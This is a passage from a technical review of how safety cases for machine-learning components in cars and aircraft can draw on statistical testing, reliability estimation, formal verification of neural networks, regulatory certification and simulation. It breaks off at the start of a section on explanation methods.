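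Information can also leak through the choice of model. Suppose a team trains 20 models, each with a true failure rate of 10⁻⁴, and tests them all on the same 30,000 independent samples. Each model has a 5% chance of passing without a failure, so if their failures are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The team would then claim a bound of 10⁻⁴ for a model it had selected because it passed by chance. The hidden verification data in AMLAS reduce this risk. If the chosen model fails and the developers retrain it, they need new verification data before they can use the 3/n rule again.

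A coverage measure can show how different two data sets are. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* divides the number of combinations of conditions that occur in operation but not in training by the number that occur in operation. If cars meet 200 pairs of conditions and 30 of them are missing from the training data, the result is 15%. If a test set is compared with the training data in the same way, a result of zero would mean that the test gives no evidence about new combinations. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) applied combinatorial measures to the problem of predicting how a model trained on one data set would perform on another.

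### Rare conditions and the remaining risk

As developers fix the common failures, rare conditions account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose a network fails in 1 in 100,000 ordinary encounters but in 5% of encounters with low sun on a wet road, and 1 in 1,000 encounters happen in those conditions. The overall failure rate is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, and the rare condition contributes five-sixths of it.

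A representative test of 30,000 encounters would include only about 30 with low sun on a wet road, and the whole test would have roughly a 1 in 6 chance of showing no failures. If it showed none, the bound of 10⁻⁴ would be correct for the average encounter, but the team could claim only that the failure rate in the rare condition is below about 10%. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a similar difficulty with randomly chosen routes, where covering rare road layouts takes a very large number of tests. A team needs about 3/q random samples to have a 95% chance of including a condition at least once, where q is how often it occurs.

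This is a good reason to collect extra data on rare, difficult conditions and weight the results. With 3,000 failure-free encounters in low sun on wet roads, the team could bound the failure rate there at 0.1%, which would contribute at most 10⁻⁶ to the overall rate. This method works only for conditions already identified, and it depends on a good estimate of how often they occur.

### Reliability from cells and operating frequencies

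Zhao and colleagues took the idea of weighting much further in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the network's failure rate in each, and weight it by how often inputs from that cell occur in operation. These frequencies form the operational profile. The probability of misclassifying a random input is

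λ = w₁λ₁ + w₂λ₂ + … + wₘλₘ,

where wᵢ is the frequency of cell i and λᵢ is the failure rate inside it.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended and tested the method. Their main example is a challenge from Siemens Mobility, in which a model classifies points in a square. The points could represent red and green traffic lights. The closest points with different labels were 0.004013 apart, so they divided the square into 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells, each 0.004 wide, so that each should contain only one correct label. They estimated each cell's frequency from the density of the available data, and its failure rate by testing random points inside it. They also tested the method on two other artificial data sets, with sparser and denser points.

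| Data set | Error on test data | Average failure rate of cells, unweighted | Weighted by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| Sparse points | 8.00% | 0.80% | 0.83% |
| Dense points | 0.79% | 0.47% | 0.52% |

In the Siemens example, an unweighted average would have been too optimistic. Weighting raises the estimate by 64%, because the model makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the two classes, where points are also common.

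The estimates are well below the ordinary test error, by a factor of almost ten for the sparse points. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness. Their treatment of empty cells may also contribute. When a cell contains no labelled data, they treat the network's most common answer there as correct, so if the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no failures. Sparse data leave more cells empty, which is consistent with the gap being largest for the sparse points.

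The reported confidence bounds also need checking. For the Siemens example, the estimate is 0.4891% and the 97.5% upper bound is 0.4899%. The formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives the published bound only if the column labelled as variances actually contains standard deviations. If it does contain variances, the bound should be about 0.88%.

Images have far too many cells to test them all. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each image to 8 or 16 numbers with an autoencoder, estimate the frequencies in that smaller space, and test a random selection of cells. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the weighted failure rate was much lower than the unweighted one, but the uneven frequencies made the upper bound fairly loose.

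They also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that recognises six objects, including a pipe and an oil barrel, and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, improved the underwater vehicle's estimated reliability but reduced the robot's mean average precision from 0.98 to nearly 0.81. They warn that such a large loss can outweigh the gain in robustness.

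The result depends on seven assumptions:

1. Inputs with different correct labels are always some minimum distance apart, and the data are good enough to estimate it.
2. The data reflect the operational profile.
3. All inputs in a small enough cell have the same correct label.
4. The network does better than random guessing in every cell.
5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell.
6. The estimates of frequencies and failure rates are independent.
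7. For images, the random selection of cells is the main source of uncertainty.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often conflicts with developers' aim of collecting balanced training data. They suggest weighting the data or updating the frequencies in operation. The fourth assumption fails where the network is consistently wrong, which is where a safety engineer most needs the method to work. Dong and colleagues doubt that any other method achieves the same rigour with weaker assumptions. Even if all seven assumptions hold, λ applies to one random input, so it does not show whether a car will miss the same pedestrian in eight consecutive frames.

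### Does coverage predict performance?

Complete single-value coverage in the training data does not ensure that a system can handle new combinations of those values. In *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which gives 64 possible tasks. Every training set included each object, container and button at least once, but success on unseen combinations was 0.83% after training on 4 tasks, 24% after 8 and 82% after 16. For training sets of the same size, the robot generally did better on a new task if it had already seen more of the task's pairs, such as its object with its container. A set of 16 tasks chosen to include every pair exactly once gave 78.2% success on the other 48, almost the same as the 78.6% overall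 success after training on all 64.

This is good evidence for pairwise coverage of training data in a task with three independent choices. Wang and colleagues expect that longer tasks may need higher-order combinations. Variety alone was not enough when the correct action depended on a relation between the choices.

Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a less consistent relationship in a pilot study of several classical machine learning algorithms. They measured how often each combination occurred in the training data, because a model may learn little from a single example. Making the frequencies more uneven sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not always help. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) examined a related measure, the share of inputs that resemble the training data in a network's internal representation.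 Across 50 trained models, this share correlated significantly with accuracy on only one of the radar-image data sets, where the correlation was only 0.30 to 0.36.

Part of the disagreement comes from using coverage for different purposes. Dong and colleagues distinguish testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability. Pairwise coverage suits finding faults because it forces developers to try combinations they might otherwise overlook. Wiesbrock wants to estimate accuracy in use, and reports earlier experiments in which even rough models of frequency did significantly better than combinatorial selection.

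None of these studies compared the coverage of a vehicle's data before deployment with its later failures on the road. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) studied several companies that test autonomous driving systems. The engineers interviewed described adding scenarios from road data and from AI tools, but reported no established method for deciding when they had enough scenarios.

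## What does a formal proof add to the argument?

Testing checks a network only on the inputs tried, so a team needs statistics to draw any conclusion about other inputs. A formal proof shows that the network's output has a specified property for every input in a defined set, even if the set is infinite.

A common example is local robustness. Suppose a network correctly assigns the input x₀ to class c, and f_k(x) is its score for class k. The network is locally robust at x₀ with radius ε if

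f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other class k, and for every x whose values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε.

For an image, this means that no combination of pixel changes up to ε can alter the answer. Some networks output a quantity, such as the remaining life of a bearing, instead of a class. For these networks, the corresponding property is local stability, which means that the output stays between a lower and an upper limit for every input in the set (Ducoffe, 2024, *Robustness Verification*).

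### A proof small enough to do by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are the brightness of two parts of an image. It calculates

h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.9),

and reports a pedestrian if the margin m = h₁ − 2h₂ is positive. At x₀ = (0.6, 0.4) the margin is 0.6. We want to prove that it stays positive for ε = 0.1, when x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.3 and 0.5.

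The quick method is to bound each unit separately. h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₂ at most 0.3, so m is at least 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. That settles nothing, because the two extremes can't occur together: h₁ is smallest when x₁ = 0.5, and h₂ is largest when x₁ = 0.7. So we split the problem at the point where h₂ switches on:

- If x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.9, then h₂ = 0 and m = 2x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.6.
- If x₁ + x₂ > 0.9, then m = 1.8 − 3x₂, which is at least 0.3.

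The margin is therefore at least 0.3 everywhere in the set. For ε = 0.25 the property is false, and a search would find a counterexample such as (0.6, 0.65), where m = −0.15.

According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), the best current verifiers also combine bounds with splitting. Splitting is difficult because a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A verifier therefore needs bounds tight enough to rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

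### Three ways for a correct proof to miss the point

In an AMLAS safety case, a proof can support the claim that the model meets an ML safety requirement. Even a correct proof contributes to safety only if the property it proves captures the safety requirement, the verified model matches the deployed one, and the input set covers real conditions.

In an example requirement from Hawkins and colleagues, every box that a pedestrian detector produces must be at most 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. A detector that never produces a box provably meets this requirement, and one that draws boxes around people's feet would also pass. Local robustness has a similar weakness, since a network that always outputs "no pedestrian" is perfectly robust on every image of an empty road. Zheng and colleagues therefore argue that verified properties of a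 model give practical assurance only when engineers connect them to the requirements of the whole system.

The deployed network can differ from the verified one even without retraining, because many verifiers model the arithmetic as exact, while computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. Two processors that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different scores.

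Quantisation makes larger changes. To fit a network on a small computer, engineers often store each weight in 8 bits, which allows only 256 values. Suppose the software for our small network stores numbers in steps of 0.25 and rounds down, so the 0.9 in h₂ becomes 0.75. The smallest margin for ε = 0.1 then falls from 0.3 to 0, and the property no longer holds.

Engineers can repair the argument by verifying the quantised network itself, or by showing that its margin never differs from the original network's by more than some δ within the input set. If δ is below 0.3, the original proof carries over. The 2026 version of the competition's specification language allows a single property to refer to several networks, which should make such comparisons easier to express.

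Rounding also causes trouble for the competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that did not quite meet the specification, so two tools could both count as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. They did not penalise a tool if the output missed by up to 10⁻⁴, but such a counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline answers still depend on the software that runs the network.

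The set of inputs a proof covers can be far too small to be useful. One competition problem concerns an indoor robot that recognises objects while its camera moves. The example movements are 0.00001 metres (a hundredth of a millimetre) and 0.00025 degrees. The camera moves much farther than that as the robot drives across a room, so a proof over that set gives almost no assurance about the next frame.

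### Collision avoidance with five inputs

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for drones. Researchers have built an experimental version from 45 small neural networks. Each network has 300 hidden units and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It outputs scores for five possible advisories, such as "clear of conflict" or a turn, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

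The standard benchmark has ten properties. Verifiers check four on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which makes 186 queries. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per query.

One property is that the network must not choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved it for 42 of the 45 networks in *Reluplex* (2017). The proof covers every distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with the drone flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other aircraft at 960 or more. At those speeds they would close the distance between them in less than a second. The proof rules out one absurd answer, but it does not show that the advisory comes early enough or that following it avoids a collision. To show either, engineers need a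 model of how both aircraft move, or simulations and flight tests.

### Haze on a road sign

With five inputs, a box of numbers can describe a real situation. For images, Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, replaced the usual box with a formula for haze:

new pixel = (1 − ε) × old pixel + ε × haze colour.

At ε = 0 the image is clear, and at ε = 1 it is a single solid colour. Varying ε can change every pixel a great deal, but ε is the only unknown, so the proof is easier than one about arbitrary changes of the same size.

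They trained six networks to read German speed limits from images of 32 × 32 pixels. They proved results for two small ones, on 30 images of one type of sign that each network had classified correctly. For each image they found the smallest ε that caused a mistake. Three of the results show why the choice of set matters:

| Image | Network A, any pixel changes | Network A, haze | Network B, any pixel changes | Network B, haze |
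|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.623 | 0.006 | 0.525 |
| 114 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.225 |
| 47 | 0.006 | 0.592 | 0.006 | 0.752 |

On image 4, network B tolerates arbitrary changes three times as large as network A does, but it fails in thinner haze than A does. A team that chose between them by local robustness could pick the worse one for a foggy road.

The proofs cover every level of haze up to the limit, whereas a test at one level could miss a failure at a lower one. In practice, tests found the same threshold as the proofs for each of the 30 images. The two small networks were only 82% and 85% accurate on clear images. The two most accurate networks, at over 98%, were convolutional networks, which the team tested but did not verify.

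The formula also assumes uniform haze. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, but the approximation is reasonable for a flat sign at one distance. A safety case would still need measurements to connect ε to visibility on the road. The AMLAS stop-sign example also lacks such measurements, since its fog threshold of 0.5 is only illustrative.

### An aircraft that steers by camera

A controller's output affects its next input, so a proof about one output isn't enough. Suppose a network corrects an aircraft's sideways distance p from the centre line once a second, and the next distance is p + u, where u is the correction. A verifier proves that u is always within 0.4 m of −0.5p when the aircraft is within 5 m of the line. The next distance is then at most

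0.5 × 5 + 0.4 = 2.9 m.

The aircraft therefore can't leave the 5 m band, and repeating the calculation shows that it ends up within about 0.8 m of the line. This is a closed-loop proof because it includes the effect of each correction on what happens next.

A controller that uses a camera receives an image instead of p, and nobody has an exact formula for what the camera would record at each position. *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* trained a second network to generate runway images from the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Joining this generator to the controller makes one network with four inputs, which a verifier can handle. The paper proved that, for the images that the generator can produce, the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre.

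Ladner and colleagues include this combined network, with 203,000 parameters, among the 2026 problems. The queries have the same form as our proof about u, in that the output must stay within a margin of a linear function of the inputs. The two extra numbers range from −0.8 to 0.8.

Testing is needed to determine whether the generated images cover the real ones. If the training images contained no puddles, the generator probably can't produce them, and the proof would not apply on a wet taxiway. The closed-loop result also depends on a model of how the aircraft responds to steering.

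### How large a network can verifiers handle?

The number of parameters is a poor guide. The networks in the 2026 competition range from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, but some queries about the largest one change only a single pixel. The object detector is a cut-down version of YOLO that takes images of 52 × 52 pixels, or 8,112 values, while a high-definition frame has over six million.

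Verifiers do well on problems of this kind. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reported 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and the 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. But the queries were chosen to suit a competition, so the 94% success rate doesn't carry over to the networks in a car.

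Results for image classifiers trained to be easy to verify are more informative. The pixel values here run from 0 to 1, and each query had up to 1,000 seconds:

| Images | Allowed change per value | Correct | Proved correct and robust | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes) | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

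These images are small and the allowed changes are barely visible, but the first network has a proof for only two images in three. The verifier ran out of time on a few of the rest. On most of them, the network is wrong or isn't robust, which a faster verifier would not change.

A safety case also has to justify trust in the verifier. The organisers recorded 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A track record is useful, but Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is better. They want verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that a reviewer would need to trust only the checker.

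### What aviation authorities accept

In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on the use of formal methods in learning assurance, which means showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. Its practical example was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings for maintenance on the ground. The study concluded that formal methods can help to meet several of EASA's objectives on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development to scale.

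Collins supplied a similar problem to the verification competition, with networks of 60,000 to 262,000 parameters. Some queries change 2 to 16 sensor readings by 5 to 40% and check that the estimate stays stable. Others check that the estimate moves in the right direction as readings change. These properties are closer to what an engineer wants from the component than robustness to tiny pixel changes.

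EASA has continued this work in the MLEAP research project, which selected ACAS Xu as one of three test cases. But EASA has not made proofs a standard route to approval. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists formal analysis among the methods that EASA is still exploring as acceptable means of compliance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) notes that EASA does not specify which tools or processes developers should use.

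Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. EASA will not at first accept learned components at levels A or B. It also asks developers to show that a trained model's behaviour does not degrade when it is converted for the aircraft's computer, which is the same claim about the deployed network as before.

The American regulator, the FAA, works case by case. It has agreed with Collins on a means of compliance for a level D network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the supporting evidence as test results and documentation of the design, data and training, and mention no formal proof. The FAA does expect developers to set requirements for a network's sensitivity to changes in its input. A robustness proof could put a limit on that sensitivity, but the FAA wants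 evidence about the system as deployed.

A joint European and American standard, ED-324/ARP6983, may clarify the position. Members of the standard's working group presented the draft's use of formal methods in EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025). ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) reports that the first release will cover only levels C and D, and that as of June 2026 its publication was planned for the end of the year.

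Work on level A is still at the research stage. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) develop an argument for a hypothetical system that uses cameras to align an aircraft after touchdown. They conclude that analysing the model in isolation is not enough for safety-critical uses. The FAA sponsored the report but has not adopted it as policy.

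### Strongest evidence, or the easiest part?

Proofs are arguably the strongest evidence about a network. As the linear detector example showed, no practical number of random tests is likely to find the worst combination of small changes, but a verifier would. When a proof fails, the counterexample also gives developers something specific to fix.

The opposing view is that proofs settle the easiest part, because the hard questions are which property matters and which inputs will occur. A short calculation supports this. If a proof rules out failure for every input in a set S, then

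P(failure) ≤ P(input outside S).

To support the braking car's limit of 10⁻⁵ per encounter in this way, the team would have to show that fewer than 1 encounter in 100,000 falls outside S. By the 3/n rule, that takes 300,000 encounters that all fall inside S, as many as a failure-free test would need without a proof. A proof of local robustness helps even less, because S then consists of tiny regions around the test images. Almost every new frame lies outside them, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

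The calculation gives a much better result for a network like those in ACAS Xu, which has only five inputs. A runtime monitor can check whether all five lie within the ranges covered by the proof, and switch to a simpler controller when they don't. The team can then rely on the proof without estimating how often inputs fall outside those ranges, though it still has to show that the simpler controller is safe. Proofs are therefore most valuable for planners and controllers with a few well-defined inputs. They are much less useful for the perception network that supplies those inputs, because the monitor may not detect its mistakes.

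## When does simulation count as evidence?

Formal proofs reveal little about how a perception network behaves in traffic, and developers can't safely test situations such as a child running in front of a real car, so they turn to simulators. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Waymo, 2020) describes replaying recorded drives on a large scale and simulating what the car would have done if its human operator had not taken over. By then, Waymo's cars had driven over 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of them without a human driver.

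How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what developers use it for:

| Use | What the simulator has to get right | How an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Generating training data | The features the network learns from | The network does badly on real test data |
| Finding failures | The cause of the failure | Engineers cannot reproduce the failure with a real car |
| Estimating a failure rate | How often each situation occurs, and how often the system fails in it | Possibly only through crashes on the road |

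Poor training data waste developers' time, but they don't create a false safety claim if the test data are real. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) describes laser-based detectors that were trained on digital twins (virtual copies) of two road junctions, in Hannover and Los Angeles, and tested on real recordings. The twins contained no walking pedestrians, and each simulated frame had about 220,000 laser points, compared with 50,000 in the test frames. Correcting such differences improved the score more than any change to the detector. If the researchers had tested on the twins instead, a detector's inability to recognise walking pedestrians would not have lowered its score.

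A simulator used to find failures can be inaccurate in many ways, because engineers can try to reproduce each failure on a test track. Euro NCAP, a European car safety rating programme, lets manufacturers assume perfect perception in its virtual crash-avoidance tests. Such a test can show that a car brakes too late for a pedestrian it has detected, but a pass is no evidence that the car would detect the pedestrian in the first place.

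### The UNECE credibility framework

The main official account of how to justify a simulator comes from UNECE, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose vehicle forum adopted the driverless-car rules of June 2026. The European Union's 2024 text of an earlier UN regulation, on driver assistance, sets out the framework in an annex. The JRC, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, offers more detailed guidance for driverless vehicles. For the braking car, the argument might run as follows:

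1. State the intended use. The makers want to show that the car stops for pedestrians in daylight at up to 50 km/h, on dry and wet roads. They also say how much the approval decision will depend on the simulator, since greater dependence and more serious possible harm call for more evidence.
2. Check the software. Engineers look for coding and rounding errors, and vary the inputs to find those that matter most, such as tyre grip.
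3. Validate each model. They compare simulated camera images with real ones, simulated braking with measured braking, and simulated pedestrians with recorded ones. They then validate the models together.
4. Compare matched runs. The car drives towards a dummy on a track, and engineers reproduce each run in the simulator. They compare when the car detects the dummy, when it starts to brake and where it stops. The JRC wants these scenarios to differ from the ones used to tune the simulator.
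5. Quantify the error. Engineers estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the modelling assumptions, and work out its effect on the results. If the real car may stop 0.8 m farther on than the simulated one, a simulated run that ends 0.5 m short of the pedestrian should not count as a pass.
6. Limit the claim. If all the track tests took place on dry tarmac, the makers either test on wet tarmac as well or remove wet roads from the claim.

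The JRC distinguishes four levels of reliance on a simulator. At the lowest, developers use it to become familiar with the system and get no credit towards approval. At the second, they use it to choose critical physical tests. At the third, simulation results count towards approval for part of the testing, and at the highest, simulation replaces physical tests altogether.

Under the framework, the manufacturer chooses how closely simulation and reality must agree and justifies that choice to an assessor. The JRC considers it practically impossible to set meaningful thresholds for every kind of simulator. It treats a correlation close to 1 as a sign of good agreement, but the correlation is also 1 if the simulated car always brakes exactly 20% harder than the real one. Other measures on the JRC's list, such as the root mean square error, would reveal the difference. The JRC also suggests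 testing the hypothesis that the model is accurate, and accepting the model unless the test rejects that hypothesis. A manufacturer could pass this test more easily with three track runs than with thirty, because a small sample seldom reveals even a large error.

Regulators are still settling the details. A proposed amendment of June 2026 to the driverless-car rules, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. Under a European Commission proposal of April 2026, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors would be expected to keep their own virtual tests within that scope. For virtual testing of vehicles more generally, the points still to be agreed after a workshop in May 2026 included uncertainties, safety margins and credibility levels, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing*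 (2026).

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

A simulator can model the car perfectly and still give the wrong failure rate, because the rate also depends on how often dangerous situations arise. Suppose the simulator draws its runs at random from a model of town traffic. In 1% of runs a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. The car fails in 1% of those runs and never fails in the others, so the predicted rate is

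0.01 × 0.01 = 1 failure in 10,000 runs.

If pedestrians on real streets step out from behind vans five times as often, the true rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 1 in 2,000. The size of the correction depends on how many of the failures come from that scenario and on whether the simulator has other faults:

| Reality, compared with the simulator | True failure rate |
|---|---|
| The scenario is 5 times as common, and all failures occur in it | 1 in 2,000 |
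| The scenario is 5 times as common, and half the simulated failures occur in it | About 1 in 3,400 |
| The scenario is 5 times as common, all failures occur in it, and the car fails in it twice as often | 1 in 1,000 |
| The scenario is 5 times as rare, and all failures occur in it | 1 in 50,000 |

More simulation runs don't bring the estimate closer to the true failure rate. A million runs would produce about 100 failures and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2 failures per 10,000 runs. The interval is narrow, but the true rate of 5 per 10,000 lies far outside it.

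*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) separates how often a scenario occurs from how well the car performs in it. The paper divides the tolerable number of failures per hour by the number of times the scenario occurs per hour to get the share of runs in which the car may fail. If the makers tolerate one failure in 100,000 hours and the scenario occurs once every 10 hours, the car may fail in 1 run in 10,000. If it occurs once every 2 hours, the limit is 1 in 50,000, and a car that fails in 1 run in 10,000 no longer passes. Engineers can correct the frequency from road recordings without repeating the simulations, but the speeds and distances within the scenario still have to be realistic.

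Even with the right frequencies, severe crashes need a very large number of runs. Myers and Saigol consider a limit of one fatal crash in 10 million runs. By the 3/n rule, a car needs about 30 million runs without one to show that it meets the limit. Yet two fatal crashes in 10 million runs would not show that the car is unsafe, because a car exactly at the limit would have two or more 26% of the time. (Myers and Saigol give 18%, which is the probability of exactly two.)

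### When the averages agree and the failures don't

Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector on 1,000 real encounters and on a simulated version of each. The detector misses the pedestrian in 50 real encounters and 50 simulated ones, so both miss rates are 5%. If only 10 encounters are missed in both versions, engineers could fix every simulated failure and leave 40 real ones untouched. A comparison of matched runs should therefore report how many failures occur in both versions.

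*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, found that failures in simulation may carry over only partly to a physical vehicle, and that different simulators can give different results for the same driver-assistance system. Of the 235 studies, 132 made a direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality, but only 61 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor agreement, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only how realistic the camera images are can't show whether the remaining differences from reality would change the result of a braking test.

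*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses unusually close matches between real and synthetic images. The experiment used 96 real road photographs from Karlsruhe and a virtual data set that copies the camera's path frame by frame. Ten image generators each produced a synthetic counterpart of every photograph. Three fixed networks then processed both versions. One predicted the steering angle, one marked the drivable road and one marked the lane lines. That gave 10 × 96 × 3 = 2,880 comparisons. The researchers also estimated which parts of each image the network relied on by searching for a small change that would shift its output.

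In 426 comparisons (15%), the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and for agreement between the network's outputs, but the network relied on markedly different parts of the two images. For example, a steering network might rely on the lane markings in the photograph but on something in the sky in the synthetic image. It would then steer correctly in the simulator for a reason that might not hold on the road.

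The rankings only compare images within the experiment, so these 426 cases cannot be counted as 426 failures. None of the generators was a close substitute for the photographs. With the basic generator, the drivable areas that the network marked in the real and synthetic images overlapped by only 38% on average. The estimates of what a network relied on were also unstable, because a second estimation method ranked the generators differently for two of the three networks.

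One finding doesn't depend on those estimates. The generator with the highest average overlap for drivable road, at 58%, produced images that failed a quality check on every frame screened. A developer who chose a generator by that average would have picked one with visibly broken images.

### Learned simulators and circular evidence

Many recent simulators are themselves learned models. Some reconstruct a scene from recorded drives so that engineers can view it from new positions. Others generate images or model how other road users react. *Generative AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes systems that combine reconstruction with generation to show the same street under different driving conditions. Lambertenghi and colleagues counted 41 studies that generate or alter sensor data or scenes to make simulations more realistic. Of these, 14 use diffusion models, the technology behind many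 image generators.

Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, rebuilt recorded drives inside a digital twin and trained a diffusion model to turn the twin's plain renderings into photorealistic images. A detector trained on the generated images reached 93.18% of the mean average precision of one trained on real images from the target area. A detector trained on the generated images plus real images from elsewhere did better than the one trained on local images. This is good evidence that generated images are useful for training, but it doesn't show that they could replace real images in verification. For that, developers would need to know that the detector fails on the same scenes in both kinds of image.

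The JRC's guidance offers little support for using learned image generators to estimate a failure rate. It gives its lowest grade to models that only fit recorded data, because they are reliable only within the range of those data. A generator trained on dry roads may produce a convincing picture of heavy spray, but nothing in its training ensures that a real camera would record spray that way. A physical model of how droplets scatter light can also be wrong, but engineers can check its equations against measurements and have some reason to trust it between the measured conditions.

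Using one learned model to validate another can make the evidence circular. Suppose a company trains a detector, an image generator and a network that scores realism on the same recordings, which include hardly anyone on crutches. When prompted for a pedestrian on crutches, the generator produces an image of someone walking normally. The detector finds the person, and the third network scores the image as realistic because it resembles the recordings. All three results look good, but the models share the same gap in their training data, which is a common-cause failure in the evidence.

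Safaei and colleagues' experiment includes a milder form of the problem. They trained some generators to make a network's output on the synthetic image match its output on the real one. For drivable road, this raised the average overlap from 38% to 44%, while the synthetic images became less similar to the virtual images they were meant to reproduce. The rise is small compared with the variation between images. Still, training a generator to produce agreement makes that agreement weaker evidence that its images are realistic. Developers need real images that were not used to train any of the models, with labels that people have checked.

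### Can simulated runs replace real ones?

One reason to use simulation is that some events are rare in real driving. If low sun on a wet road occurs in 1 encounter in 1,000, a company would need about 3 million real encounters to collect 3,000 of that kind. A simulator can produce them directly, without endangering anyone. If its results are repeatable, engineers can also rerun the same encounter after every software change. Real driving is too slow for that. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that showing a fatality rate comparable to that of human drivers would take hundreds of millions of kilometres, and that new software can require new evidence.

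Critics can answer that rare events are also where developers have the fewest real recordings to validate the simulator. And a simulator contains only the hazards that somebody put into it, as the SMIRK team found with its empty roads. A short calculation makes the objection sharper. For matched runs,

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure but simulated pass).

To support the braking car's limit of 10⁻⁵, the makers must show that the last term is below 10⁻⁵. As with formal proofs, this takes 300,000 real encounters, as many as a failure-free test would need on its own, and each must be matched with a simulated run.

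Defenders of simulation can reply that the calculation treats the simulator as a black box. Braking follows known physics, so if the simulated stopping distance is right at 30, 40 and 50 km/h, engineers have good reason to trust it at 45. A few dozen track runs can then support many simulated ones. This argument is strong for brakes and tyres but much weaker for camera images and pedestrian behaviour, which have no comparable equations.

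Developers can therefore measure on real recordings how often, and for how long, the network misses a pedestrian, then use simulation to find out what the car does after a miss of that length. Salay and colleagues took this approach when they worked out how much lost braking time causes a crash. This approach limits the claim about perception to what the real data support, and uses the simulator for the car's response, which engineers can validate on a track.

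## Can explanations of a network's output serve as evidence?

Explanation methods try to show what a network relied on to produce an output, such as the lane markings or the sky in the steering example, whereas tests, proofs and simulations show the output itself. A safety case does not have to include these methods. SMIRK's networks produce no explanations of their outputs, although Borg and colleagues discuss how understandable a model is to a human observer, who in their project would be the safety assessor.

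### What the methods compute

The small network in the section on formal proofs takes the brightness of two parts of an image, x₁ and x₂, and reports a pedestrian if this margin is positive:

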